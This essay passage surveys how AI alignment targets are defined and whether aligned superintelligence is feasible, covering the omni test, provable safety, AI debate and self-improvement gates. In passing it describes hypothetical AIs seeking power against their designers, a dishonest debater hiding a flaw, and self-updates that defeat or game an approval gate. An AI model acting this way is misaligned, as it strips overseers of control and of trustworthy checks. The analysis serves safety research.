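In *TTQ* (2025), Aaron Turner, an independent researcher who founded the AI laboratory BigMother.AI, tries to define the entire final goal of a superintelligent agent. Under this goal, also called TTQ, the agent must strive forever to act in line with a "maximally fair aggregation" of the idealised preferences of all human beings, living or future. Idealised preferences are actual, rational, well-informed and freely determined.

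The proposal has the form of a conditional. Turner starts with a superintelligent system that has no goal, S⁻, and adds TTQ to get the finished agent:

S = S⁻ + TTQ.

If S⁻ satisfies an Outer Alignment Precondition (OAP), TTQ "works as intended", whatever technology S⁻ uses. Turner works backwards from the goal to this precondition, and compares the process to hiring a babysitter. Parents write their instructions, work out what qualities a sitter would need to follow them properly, find and vet someone with those qualities, and hand over the instructions.

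Instructions will obviously work if their recipient has every quality needed to make them work, so most of the difficulty is in meeting the precondition. A system that met it would have to understand TTQ as Turner means it, or the goal wouldn't work as intended. It would also have to judge what billions of people would want if they were better informed. Turner excludes from the paper the problem of building an agent that forever pursues its goal as intended. But the conclusion is that S will strive forever, so the precondition has to ensure that too.

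Turner's August 2025 summary says the requirements set "a deliberately high bar", and the paper outlines a design called BigMom to show that they are feasible. The summary of the October draft, *TTQ* (2025), drops that phrase and says the hard problem of building a maximally aligned agent has become the "much easier" one of building a goal-less system that satisfies the precondition. The January summary of *TTQ* (2026) repeats this. By June, a later version under a new title, *Gold-Standard AGI* (2026), describes the original problem as "seemingly impossible".

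Reducing one problem to another is progress only if the second is easier. Turner's second problem may be easier in one respect, because people could examine the system before giving it a goal. But someone who doubts that people can build a superintelligence that reliably does what they mean will also doubt that they can build one that meets the precondition.

The problems with ranking outcomes also apply to this goal. The three voters in the valley could be fully rational and well informed and still disagree, because one loves wildlife and another needs a house. The phrase "maximally fair" assumes that one way of settling their disagreement is at least as fair as every other. The machine's actions would also affect which future people exist, so it would have to compare populations of different sizes, and Arrhenius's cycle arises in such comparisons.

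### What ants want, and what they would want

Turner's idealised preferences are one answer to the question of whose concepts should define success. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* starts from the other answer. The ant-aligned humans in its seven imaginary memoirs do what the ants would want "by the ants' own concepts", rather than what humans think is good for ants.

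In the first, humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters. When a disease kills the ants, the humans have no idea what to do, because they have never studied anything beyond the tasks that ants understand. In the second, humans are free to act as they like and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies.

The next three memoirs restrict the humans to prevent this, and many colonies die in each. In the first, the humans can study science in their spare time, but they act on the ants' behalf much as before. In the second, they can only give the ants information, and they can't explain a fungus to an ant. In the third, they can act on their theories, but only in ways that ants can recognize, so they steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug.

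In the sixth memoir, humans protect the ants very well. They treat the Ant Hill as sacred and fill the galaxy with laboratories to defend it from disease, meteorites and eventually the changing sun. But they may never alter an ant hill or take ants into space, even if the ants would have liked that.

Only the seventh uses idealised preferences. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides to accelerate some ants close to the speed of light so that they can see other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is a fact for the council to discover, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. If the council instead maximised ant pleasure minus pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants. Yampolskiy similarly objected to serving the people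 we wish we were.

So present concepts may leave out the antifungal drug, while idealised ones give the interpreter much power. Unlike ants, people can avoid part of this problem by describing the result they want and leaving the method open. A patient can ask a doctor to cure an infection without knowing any biochemistry. The third, fourth and fifth memoirs go wrong by restricting methods. The difficulty is worse when we can't conceive of the results themselves, as an ant can't conceive of a trip near the speed of light.

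If there are moral truths, there could be a best outcome, but we might not like it. Conitzer asks whether we would accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards. If that were right, a machine that did it would produce the best outcome without being aligned in the ordinary sense.

No memoir fully satisfies Conitzer, but he allows that some of the scenarios may not be so bad and that people might settle for one, provided they admit what they would be missing. The sixth memoir describes a success by Yudkowsky's standard, which requires only that there be survivors.

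### Settling for less

The least demanding target is to avoid catastrophe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) focuses on severe harms and doesn't specify an ideal future. This target requires only a line between catastrophes and everything else, not a complete ranking of outcomes. People will disagree about where to draw the line, but most would call the flood a catastrophe. The target doesn't require any benefit, so a machine that does nothing can meet it.

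Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* requires both avoiding loss of control of superintelligent AI and gaining access to its main benefits. An earlier set of notes with the same title sets the requirement at "some significant portion" of those benefits. This excludes the idle machine without requiring the best outcome. But it is vague, since two people could watch the same machine cure half of all cancers and disagree about whether it had met the requirement.

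Another target is an outcome that everyone finds acceptable. This avoids cycles because each person only sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, but there may be no outcome that everyone accepts. If each voter in the valley accepts only their top two choices, voter 2 rejects the reserve, voter 3 rejects the farm and voter 1 rejects the town. If they all reject only the flood, three options remain and the target doesn't help choose among them. Rules that reward broad acceptability, such as the Borda count, can choose among them, but Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that these rules favor bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

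The philosopher Will MacAskill would put off choosing a best outcome. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he calls his target "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards something truly good. He compares it to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left the decisions to later generations. This approach avoids ranking every outcome in advance, but it still requires judging which starting points leave good futures within reach. It also doesn't assure that people will choose well once they get there.

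## What a feasibility result would have to show

Once people have chosen a target, even one as modest as avoiding catastrophe, they can ask whether a superintelligence could meet it. Someone who answers yes might be making any of five claims, and each includes the ones before it:

1. **Existence:** some function from inputs to outputs would meet the target.
2. **Implementation:** a physical machine could compute that function.
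3. **Discovery:** people could find such a machine with data and computing power they can obtain.
4. **Confirmation:** they could establish, to a stated level of confidence, that they had found one.
5. **Persistence:** the machine would go on meeting the target as it learned, changed itself and gained power.

Vaccines face the same series of hurdles. A possible vaccine might protect people against a virus but be too unstable to manufacture. Even if it could be manufactured, researchers might never find it. If they do, they need trials to learn whether it works, and a vaccine that passes its trials can stop working when the virus mutates.

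Roko's lookup table shows at most that a workable design exists, and only for outcomes that people could have reached without the table. Yudkowsky thinks a workable design exists but doubts that anyone will find it in time.

Denying that an aligned superintelligence can exist means denying all five claims, but a proof that nobody can confirm alignment doesn't refute the first three. A lab could build an aligned superintelligence by luck and never know it. The theorems derived from Turing and Rice are mostly about confirmation.

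### When the two sides contradict each other

Let B be the set of systems that people could build, and let *r* be the highest level of risk they would tolerate. A feasibility result would show that

some system in B is superintelligent, does the useful work people want from it, and has a risk of at most *r*.

An impossibility result would show that

every system in B that is superintelligent and does that work has a risk above *r*.

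If both sides use the same B, the same *r* and the same definitions, exactly one of these statements is true. Published arguments often don't contradict each other because they differ in one of these terms. Roko lets B contain every finite mathematical function, while Yampolskiy sets *r* at zero. Both could be right, though an engineer would learn very little from either.

A feasibility result needs a definition of superintelligence that doesn't mention how well things turn out. Bostrom's definition meets this requirement because it concerns only ability, but Roko's premise that whatever achieves the best outcome is a superintelligence does not.

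The definition of alignment must similarly be independent of the system. If a thermostat manufacturer defines a comfortable temperature as whatever the thermostat produces, no complaint about the temperature can be valid. The definition must also exclude a machine that does nothing, which is why the statements above include useful work.

One machine must then meet both definitions at the same time. A superintelligence that is harmless only when idle, and dangerous whenever it is useful, doesn't show that a machine can be harmless and useful at once.

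Finally, a doubter should be able to accept each premise without already accepting the conclusion. The premises of a valid argument together imply its conclusion, so this test applies to each premise separately. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes passes, since it uses only basic facts about multiplication and remainders. Turner's conditional fails because his precondition is as doubtful as his conclusion.

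An impossibility result has to cover the systems that people would build, including the ones they would turn to if they learned that their first choice couldn't be aligned. A theorem about machines that rewrite themselves without restriction doesn't rule out building an aligned machine that rewrites itself within limits. The result must also hold at a level of risk that people would accept.

Carnot's theorem is a good model for a feasibility result. It limits the fraction of heat that any heat engine can turn into work, whatever the engine's design. For an engine running between a heat source at 500 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, the limit is 1 − 300/500, or 40%, which engineers can compare with what they need. Nobody has proved anything similar about superintelligence.

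### Two rival targets

Carlsmith requires that people avoid losing control and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence. People lose control, in his sense, when AIs that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended end up dominant, with humans sidelined or dead. He distinguishes three ways of not failing:

| What he calls it | Do people build superintelligent agents? | Can they safely draw on the agents' main useful abilities? |
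|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | Doesn't arise |
| Handling it | Yes | No |
| Solving it | Yes | Yes |

This target meets the conditions on definitions fairly well. Carlsmith defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where that is possible, and this definition doesn't depend on the results. Whether an AI has gone rogue depends on what people intended, so the standard doesn't come from the AI itself. An idle machine doesn't meet the target, because nobody can draw on its abilities.

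He also leaves out some supposed benefits, such as having a machine rule the world without ever accepting correction. Getting that safely would, almost by definition, require a machine with flawless values. Including it among the "main benefits" would have made the problem enormously harder just by broadening the phrase's meaning.

But people could solve Carlsmith's problem and still have a terrible future. An AI general that obeys a dictator's order to invade a neighboring country hasn't gone rogue. One company might also solve the problem just as another company's rogue AI is about to take over. Nor does Carlsmith require methods that work for the most powerful machines possible. He hopes the first safe superintelligences will help design their successors or warn that they can't do it safely, in which case humans working alone would hardly have done better.

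Yudkowsky sets a different target in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. An AI passes this "omni test" if it would stay aligned, avoid catastrophe or fail safely even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome simply by choosing it. Yudkowsky compares an AI that fails to rocket software that would blow up the engines whenever four planets lined up. NASA would fix that bug even if no such alignment was due for a century.

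He therefore wants designers to treat any harm they can predict the program would cause with unlimited power as a fault in the program. They might still put the computer in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defense.

An AI can meet either target without meeting the other. Suppose an AI does excellent medical research and would empty a bank's accounts if it could, but a secure network leaves it no way to try. Carlsmith could count this as safe use of its abilities, because he expects limits on an AI's options to contribute to safety, but the AI fails the omni test. An AI that shuts itself down whenever it gains an ability its programmers haven't approved may pass the omni test without ever being useful.

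Most people would probably fail the omni test too. We trust surgeons with scalpels, but few of us would want our surgeon to become omnipotent. So a proof that no machine could pass would leave open whether machines can be as trustworthy as surgeons. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that people can write a machine's code but not a surgeon's.

Nobody can make a machine omnipotent to see what it does, so designers have to predict what it would do by reasoning about how it works. A run of *n* trials without a failure puts the failure rate below about 3/*n*, but it gives little evidence about how the machine would behave with powers it didn't have during those trials.

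### Safe in the model

Several research programs try to provide that reasoning. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence that the AI meets the specification in the model. For a delivery drone, the model might cover wind, motors and pedestrians, and the specification might require the drone to stay at least five meters from people.

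Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't give enough confidence. A self-driving car that completes a million safe miles probably fails less than about once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

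The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as the verifier uses more computing power. In every case it is relative to the world model. Under the substitution check, "guaranteed safe" therefore becomes "meets the specification in the model, to the stated degree".

Dalrymple and colleagues do require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. But whether a model does so is a fact about the world, which no proof inside the model can establish. Let *w* be the probability that the model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters, and let *r* be the verifier's limit on the risk if both are right. Then

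the total risk of harm is at most *w* + *r*.

If *r* is one in a million and people are 99% sure of the model and the specification, they can say only that the total risk is below about 1%. Improving the proof until *r* is one in a billion hardly changes this.

The position paper doesn't prove that any powerful AI can meet its definition. Success would amount to confirmation, assuming the model is good enough, and also to persistence if the model covered everything the AI might learn or become.

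Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a bolder proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful computers to run only "proof-carrying code", meaning software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Other hardware would check proofs before acting, so a DNA synthesizer would not make anything without a proof of safety. Checking a proof takes little computation and doesn't require trusting whoever wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an AI can't do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes.

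That last claim is true if the proof's assumptions are true. A superintelligence can't make 7 a factor of 20, but it may be able to make a chip behave differently from how the proof assumes, for instance by overheating it.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" in their subtitle, but their abstract makes the narrower claim that it is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. If a guarantee means a mathematical proof, the narrower claim is close to true by definition, and it doesn't follow that people can't control an AGI in some other way. They also make a substantive argument that malicious AGIs will probably find and exploit any weakness that no proof rules out. This is a forecast, and it is plausible for badly defended systems.

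Their own example of poor security shows how much the value of a proof depends on the specification. They report that for 15 years the code that prevented an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. Proving that the lock opened only for the correct code would have helped little, because the code was so easy to guess.

Critics of these programs object that proofs are about symbols, while engineers need to know about the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for bugs that could make it fail. Nobody had a proof that the spacecraft would land safely, or that a transistor wouldn't break on the way. Similarly, a laboratory that bought a provably safe DNA synthesizer would still have to check whether its machine matched the one in the proof.

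The critics add that nobody can model the human body well enough to prove that an arbitrary stretch of DNA is harmless. Defenders reply that a specification can be much narrower, for example that the synthesizer never makes any pathogen on a fixed list. This is a good reply, but narrowing the specification to make it easier to prove also leaves more of the danger outside the proof, including any new pathogen.

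Yampolskiy quotes a related doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Goertzel also suspects that the only AGI anyone could prove safe is a fictitious one that needs far too much computing power to run. Such a proof would show that a safe AGI is possible in principle, but not that anyone could build one.

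### Learning with an adviser, and judging a debate

Other researchers prove theorems about simplified learners and judges. In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that would imply guarantees of alignment. One of her results, from 2019, concerns an agent that must learn how its world works, even though some mistakes are irreversible, but can hand any decision to an adviser. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never makes an irreversible mistake and has some chance of choosing the best action. She proves that the agent then does almost as well as if it had known its world from the start, provided it cares about a long enough future, and that it needs the adviser only occasionally.

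An idle agent would fall far short of this standard, so the theorem doesn't have the usual trivial solution. The theorem is a discovery about a toy world, because it assumes finite numbers of situations, actions and hypotheses. It also assumes that people can say which results are good and can supply an adviser who avoids disaster. Such an adviser may not exist for situations that no human has faced.

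Debate between AIs is a proposed way to judge answers too complicated for people to check directly. Suppose two AIs disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, and a judge has time to check only one step. She asks both for the state of the calculation halfway through. If they agree on it, their dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. She repeats this with the half that remains. Since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, after about 20 rounds she is left with a single step, which she checks herself, so an AI that did the calculation correctly always wins.

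In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras extended this idea to calculations that involve chance and sometimes consult human judgment. They proved that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation even if its opponent has exponentially more. Winning is harder for the honest debater when the debaters break a vague question into parts instead of following a fixed calculation, because a dishonest debater can then offer a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. In 2025 the same researchers gave a protocol in which the honest side needs only about as much computation as its opponent. It requires a stability assumption, roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in how probable each part is.

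The debate results are about confirming that an AI's answers are correct, not that the AI itself is aligned. They assume that the human judgments each debate finally rests on are right. They also show that honesty is a winning strategy, but not that training will produce debaters who use it. An AI that argued honestly in every debate could still behave badly outside debates.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

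In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. Both have since become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years.

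The project started from fuzz testing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 test programs, that every input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A small, trusted program then checked the proofs. The project took a few weeks, and Claude also repaired some bugs.

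The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could have tested them all. Turing also showed that no general method can tell which programs exit normally. The proofs exist because they are about particular programs, and Claude could find the reasons those programs work. They count against another doubt that Yampolskiy quotes, that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is most likely impossible. However, ordinary software is much easier to reason about than a machine that learns.

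The guarantees cover only the chosen test programs, running one task at a time with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. The libraries may have other bugs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar proof for a complete program on x86 processors, which are far more common. Both proofs are about the compiled instructions that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the software that translated them from human-readable code.

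A checked proof applies only to its own model and specification, and as proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a developer at Anthropic who had a Claude model formalize one of the company's software tools and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't yet answer whether the code is correct.

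Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, makes a similar distinction. Once a computer has checked a proof, nobody needs to read it, but people still have to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker itself. A failed test gives people a single case to inspect, whereas a proof makes a claim about all cases, so one mistake in a definition can make it worthless. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which of its properties have been verified.

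He compares databases to a car's engine and user interfaces to its seats. Engineers can state exactly what an engine should do, but no formula describes a good seat. Conduct is even harder to specify. A model of the machine contains everything mentioned in "The program never reads memory that doesn't belong to it", but it doesn't contain the people, causes and harm involved in "The assistant never harms anyone". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are not easy to formalize in general, though they point to some proposals.

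Suppose an assistant sends the message "Yes, go ahead." A proof can establish that the message is under 20 characters long and that sending it won't crash the mail server. Whether the message does harm depends on who asked, what they asked and what they do next, none of which is in the code. The library proofs confirm a property that people could already state, whereas stating the property is a large part of the alignment problem.

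### A gate for updates

The library proofs concern programs that stay the same. Persistence requires some way of checking a system that keeps changing. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study an AI that proposes updates to itself and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each one. The gate could be a set of tests or another AI, as long as it always reaches a decision. They want it to have two properties:

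- **Soundness:** it accepts only real improvements.
- **Completeness:** it accepts every real improvement.

The first theorem shows that no gate has both properties for all possible updates. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise, and suppose the current program scores 0. The counterexample is an update that, like the program in Turing's proof, runs the gate on itself and then makes the verdict wrong. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it.

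The second theorem also rules out a weaker guarantee, that a search will return one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any. In the counterexample, the first proposal is a program that scores 0 if the search picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and all the others are copies of the current program. Randomizing the gate doesn't help either, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the gate secret may stop an attacker from writing the problematic update, but the update still exists, so the general guarantee is still false.

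The definition of "improvement" makes little difference to the first proof, which works for any score that depends only on a program's behavior and ranks some possible behavior above another. But if the score measures only skill, a perfect gate would let through an update that made the AI more skilled and also crueler, so a result about alignment needs a score that includes alignment.

Moser and colleagues stress that they haven't ruled out self-improvement or useful gates. They show only that a gate of the kind they study can't be both sound and complete. Either property is possible alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Safety depends mainly on soundness, because missing an improvement usually only slows progress. A gate could require a proof that each update is an improvement, much as Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper does with programs.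 It would be sound but would miss infinitely many real improvements. The theorems also don't apply to a gate that consults a human, although they don't show that the human would decide correctly.

Their third theorem restores both guarantees for the search by weakening the requirement. It limits how many proposals the search considers, how long the search waits for each one, and how many steps each proposed program may take to produce its answer. Answers that take more steps don't count. The search can then run every proposal up to the step limit and return the first that beats the current program's score. If any of the proposals is an improvement by this standard, the search will find one.

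The self-referring update is no longer a problem, because the search has to run programs for the full time allowed and so takes longer than the limit. An update that tried to run the whole search before answering would run out of time and score 0. Melo and colleagues likewise got their guarantees by ensuring that machines halt.

The restored guarantee covers only the score with the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show that this score can rise while the program's real ability falls. This can happen even when nobody tries to deceive the gate and no program refers to itself. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, but all too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it solve one task quickly and give up on another altogether. The measured score rises by one each time, so the gate correctly accepts the update. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5,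 while the number of tasks the program can solve without a time limit has fallen from ten to five.

A company that gave each new version of an AI a one-day trial could approve a version whose harms take a year to appear. Small risks would also accumulate. If each update independently had a one in 10,000 chance of being approved and ruining the AI's alignment, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 updates would be about 9.5%.

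Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks in their example. They leave open how fast the real score could fall if the system proposing the updates adapted to the schedule of the longer tests.
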